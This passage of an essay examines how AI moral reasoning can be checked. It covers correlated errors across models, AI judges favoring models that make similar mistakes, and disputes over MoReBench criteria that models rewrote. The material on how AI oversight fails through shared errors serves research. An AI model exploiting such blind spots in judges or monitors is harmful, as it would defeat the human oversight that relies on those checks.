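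A researcher could plant errors in moral advice too, by inserting a false fact or a contradiction and seeing whether reviewers noticed it. But to plant a mistaken conclusion about what matters more, she would first have to decide which conclusions were mistaken, and her reviewers might reasonably disagree with her.

Other studies are less encouraging about people who check AI answers with AI help. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations made people faster, but also more reliant on its answers and worse at noticing the wrong ones. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people became more confident in a system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Huang's specialists gave their own verdicts before seeing the system's, which may have made it easier to disagree with it.

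### Models that make the same mistakes

A model and its checker can share a mistake just because they see the same misleading evidence. In an example from *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), an AI assistant searched an archive for documents from 1920 and reported that there were exactly 20. There were 4,772, but the search had listed only the first 20. Three AI verifiers all rejected the answer when the search results made clear that the list was incomplete, but they were misled too when the results left this unclear. A different search might have exposed the error, but a fourth verifier looking at the same results would have been little help.

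Models may also share mistakes because they learned from similar text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong ones would match only a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but large and accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

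Some of these matches may come from the questions rather than from the models. A question with one very tempting wrong answer will mislead many people as well. If the answer key is wrong, two models that give the right answer will appear to share a mistake. But shared errors are still a concern when one model grades another, because a grader that would give the tempting answer itself will mark it as correct.

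Goel and colleagues (2025) tested this worry in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two very accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers measured how much models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict. In simplified form, their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong answer on about 1.3%, so we expect them to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 76%, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. A score of 0 means that they agree as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 means that they always agree.

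Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. They also found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, adding judges from other companies will help less than it would if the judges made independent mistakes, and the formula that estimates three judges' accuracy from their agreement will give estimates that are too high.

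Neither study measured shared mistakes on moral questions. Kim and colleagues came closest by having models rate how well applicants suited particular jobs, which is a value judgment relative to what an employer wants. A researcher repeating their work with moral questions could easily measure how often models agree, but would need an answer key to know when they were wrong together.

An evaluator could partly check whether models share errors of value by looking for contradictions. Suppose she writes 1,000 pairs of moral cases that differ only in an irrelevant detail, such as whether the person telling the story has just had bad news. Some models probably do contradict themselves on such pairs, since Zhu and Lazar cite a study in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%. If two models each change their verdict on 20% of the pairs for unrelated reasons,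 both will change on about 4%. If both change on 15%, the correlation between their changes is about 0.69, and the same details are misleading both models.

This test would miss consistent mistakes. Two models that approved of slavery however she worded the question would get perfect scores. To look for such mistakes, she could train models on texts from different centuries or societies and compare their moral judgments. Any differences would show which judgments depend on the training text, but she would still have to decide which society's texts had produced the mistaken ones.

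### What counts as the right answer in tests of moral reasoning

Researchers who test models' moral reasoning usually use human opinion in place of an answer key. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that most tests only measure whether a model's answers match people's values. Such a test asks the model to predict

P(j | q, π),

the probability that members of a population π will give judgment j on question q. Few tests ask whether the model can take the principles of an ethical theory and derive a judgment from them with a valid justification.

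A model can be good at predicting people's moral opinions but bad at working out what their moral beliefs imply, or the reverse. In a town that keeps slaves, a model might predict the citizens' opinion of slavery perfectly but fail to detect that it conflicts with their belief that nobody harmless deserves to be in chains. Another model might infer from that belief that slavery should be abolished, but do badly at predicting what the citizens would say.

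Kierans and colleagues want experts to write down what each major moral theory implies in particular cases, so that researchers can check derivations against their answers. This would be useful because a model that misjudges what utilitarianism implies about a case has made a mistake that even utilitarianism's critics can recognise. But the correct answers would depend on the theory, just as the verdict on Rex depended on the building's rule about large dogs. Experts might also disagree about how to apply the theory, since Balagopalan and colleagues found that people who judged violations directly reached different verdicts even with simple rules.

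MoReBench, a more ambitious test, grades models' answers to 1,000 moral dilemmas without requiring a single correct verdict. Philosophers wrote criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer identifies everyone affected, and an AI judge decides whether a model's answer meets each one. In the original results, leading models met only about 60% to 75% of the criteria by weight.

Zhu and Lazar argue that this made the models look worse than they are, because a sensible answer to a dilemma doesn't mention everything that could matter. They had the models write criteria, as the philosophers had done. The AI judge then checked how much of the content of the philosophers' criteria the models' criteria covered.

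| Model | Philosophers' content covered by its criteria | Original score for its answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| **LLaMA 3.2 3B** | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific by MoReBench's own standards. They had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite such criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

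Scores can be expected to rise when criteria become more general, because general criteria are easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar can reply that the original criteria broke the benchmark's rules, but someone has to decide whether "suitable and humane" is too strict or exactly what a good answer should contain. One AI model made that decision, another reviewed it, and a third scored the answers. All three might favor a certain kind of answer, and the higher scores wouldn't show this.

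The small models' results also make the scores hard to interpret. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered nearly as much of the philosophers' content as Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, another small model, Gemma 3 4B, scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4. Perhaps listing moral considerations is easy and weighing them is much harder. Someone deciding whether to tell a dying friend the truth may know that honesty and kindness both matter, but not which matters more. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that the criteria don't properly test whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given. They also point out that nobody collected human answers to the same dilemmas, so it is unclear whether 60% is better or worse than a person would score.

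Agreement with human raters can show that a model recognises the considerations they care about, which matters if the model gives people advice. But it can't identify a model that judges better than the raters do. If raters are right about 90% of some questions, a model that is always right will score only 90% for agreement, even though a model that copies the raters' mistakes will score 100%.

This problem affects factual questions too. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts who checked claims in news reports agreed only moderately, scoring 0.39, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Senior fact-checkers then reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had called false and experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. For instance, one report said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired,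 but the fact-checkers could establish from evidence that some remained. If an AI judge disagreed with the slaveholding town about slavery, the citizens would probably record the disagreement as the judge's mistake, and a review by the town's most respected citizens wouldn't help.

### Whether AI systems could be good at philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, worries that AI will advance technology much faster than philosophy, and that serious philosophical errors will go unnoticed as a result. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), he compared the problem to image generators that made impressive pictures but often gave people the wrong number of fingers. Philosophical errors may be harder to spot than this comparison suggests, because anyone can count fingers. If an AI system makes a subtle mistake about whether digital minds can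 suffer, most readers may find its reasoning as convincing as a correct argument.

One reply is that AI systems don't need to get philosophy right at the start. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that tries to do what its operator wants. Such a system can misunderstand what the operator wants, but it will also try to help her find and correct its mistakes. This reply gives a good reason to keep decisions reversible while people think. It is less reassuring about mistakes that neither the system nor its operator would recognise, especially if they take an irreversible step in the meantime.

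Writers at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, regard the lack of ground truth as a bottleneck in getting AI help with questions of value. They note that long-run forecasts have the same problem. Developers can train a system on forecasts that resolve within a month, but the forecasting tournament can't yet show whether skill at those carries over to forecasts about 2100.

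Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous philosophy writer, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for Forethought. The post gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One of its arguments is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars continue to exist after moving beyond the observable universe. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for their ability to do philosophy, so general intelligence may be enough to produce that ability. Street would answer that evolution may have given people widely shared moral beliefs without making them true, and an AI system trained on human writing could inherit those beliefs.

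The post also describes two ways to build such systems. In the first, the "escalating ladder", philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning rather than on their conclusions. The best systems then grade the next generation, which grades the one after that. This could work because people can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, much as a weak chess player can recognise a stronger one. But philosophy has no equivalent of a game's result to check these judgments against. If the first philosophers are too impressed by elegant arguments, each generation may argue more elegantly without becoming more accurate. Bentham's Bulldog also concedes that the best possible Kantian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the best possible utilitarian, in which case the ladder wouldn't lead to a single answer.

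The post suggests training several systems and trusting them where they converge. The studies of correlated errors give reason to doubt that the systems' agreement would be good evidence, at least if they learned from the same books.

The other proposal comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build many systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuition or simplicity. They would test these systems on mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask the most successful ones about philosophy. This has an advantage over the ladder, because a system with bad methods could fail in ways that people can't explain away.

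Two systems could do equally well on every testable question and still disagree about ethics. Suppose one gives animals' pain as much weight as similar human pain and the other gives it a hundredth as much. Both can predict how a pig will behave and what it will cost to feed, so testing those predictions need not show which weighting is right. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that success at testable questions may not be enough if a system must also start with the right moral intuitions.

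A reader replied to the post, predicting that a system far smarter than any human will say that moral realism is false, and that philosophers like the author will refuse to accept it. A system could just as easily endorse realism and have readers not believe it. In either case, people would have to decide whether the system had found their mistake or made one of its own. Its record in mathematics would give them some reason to listen, but the disagreement might come from a difference in values that work in mathematics doesn't test.

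The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets a narrower target in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). Developers might try to build systems that extend human reasoning to new questions in ways people would endorse, without first settling whether moral truths exist independently of human attitudes. People can partly test for this by holding back a problem that some philosophers have already worked through, asking a system to reason about it, and seeing whether those philosophers find its reasoning acceptable.

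Bentham's Bulldog suggests that if moral truths depend on human attitudes, they should be easier for AI to discover, because what people would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. Researchers can check this for circumstances they can create, such as a month of reading and discussion, but not for ideal reflection, which nobody can carry out. A moral realist can also object that a system which reasons as humans would endorse may repeat mistakes that all humans make. Carlsmith's target would still rule out a system whose values people would reject after careful thought. But if the citizens of the slaveholding town had built a system to reason as they would endorse, its answers might have reassured them about slavery.
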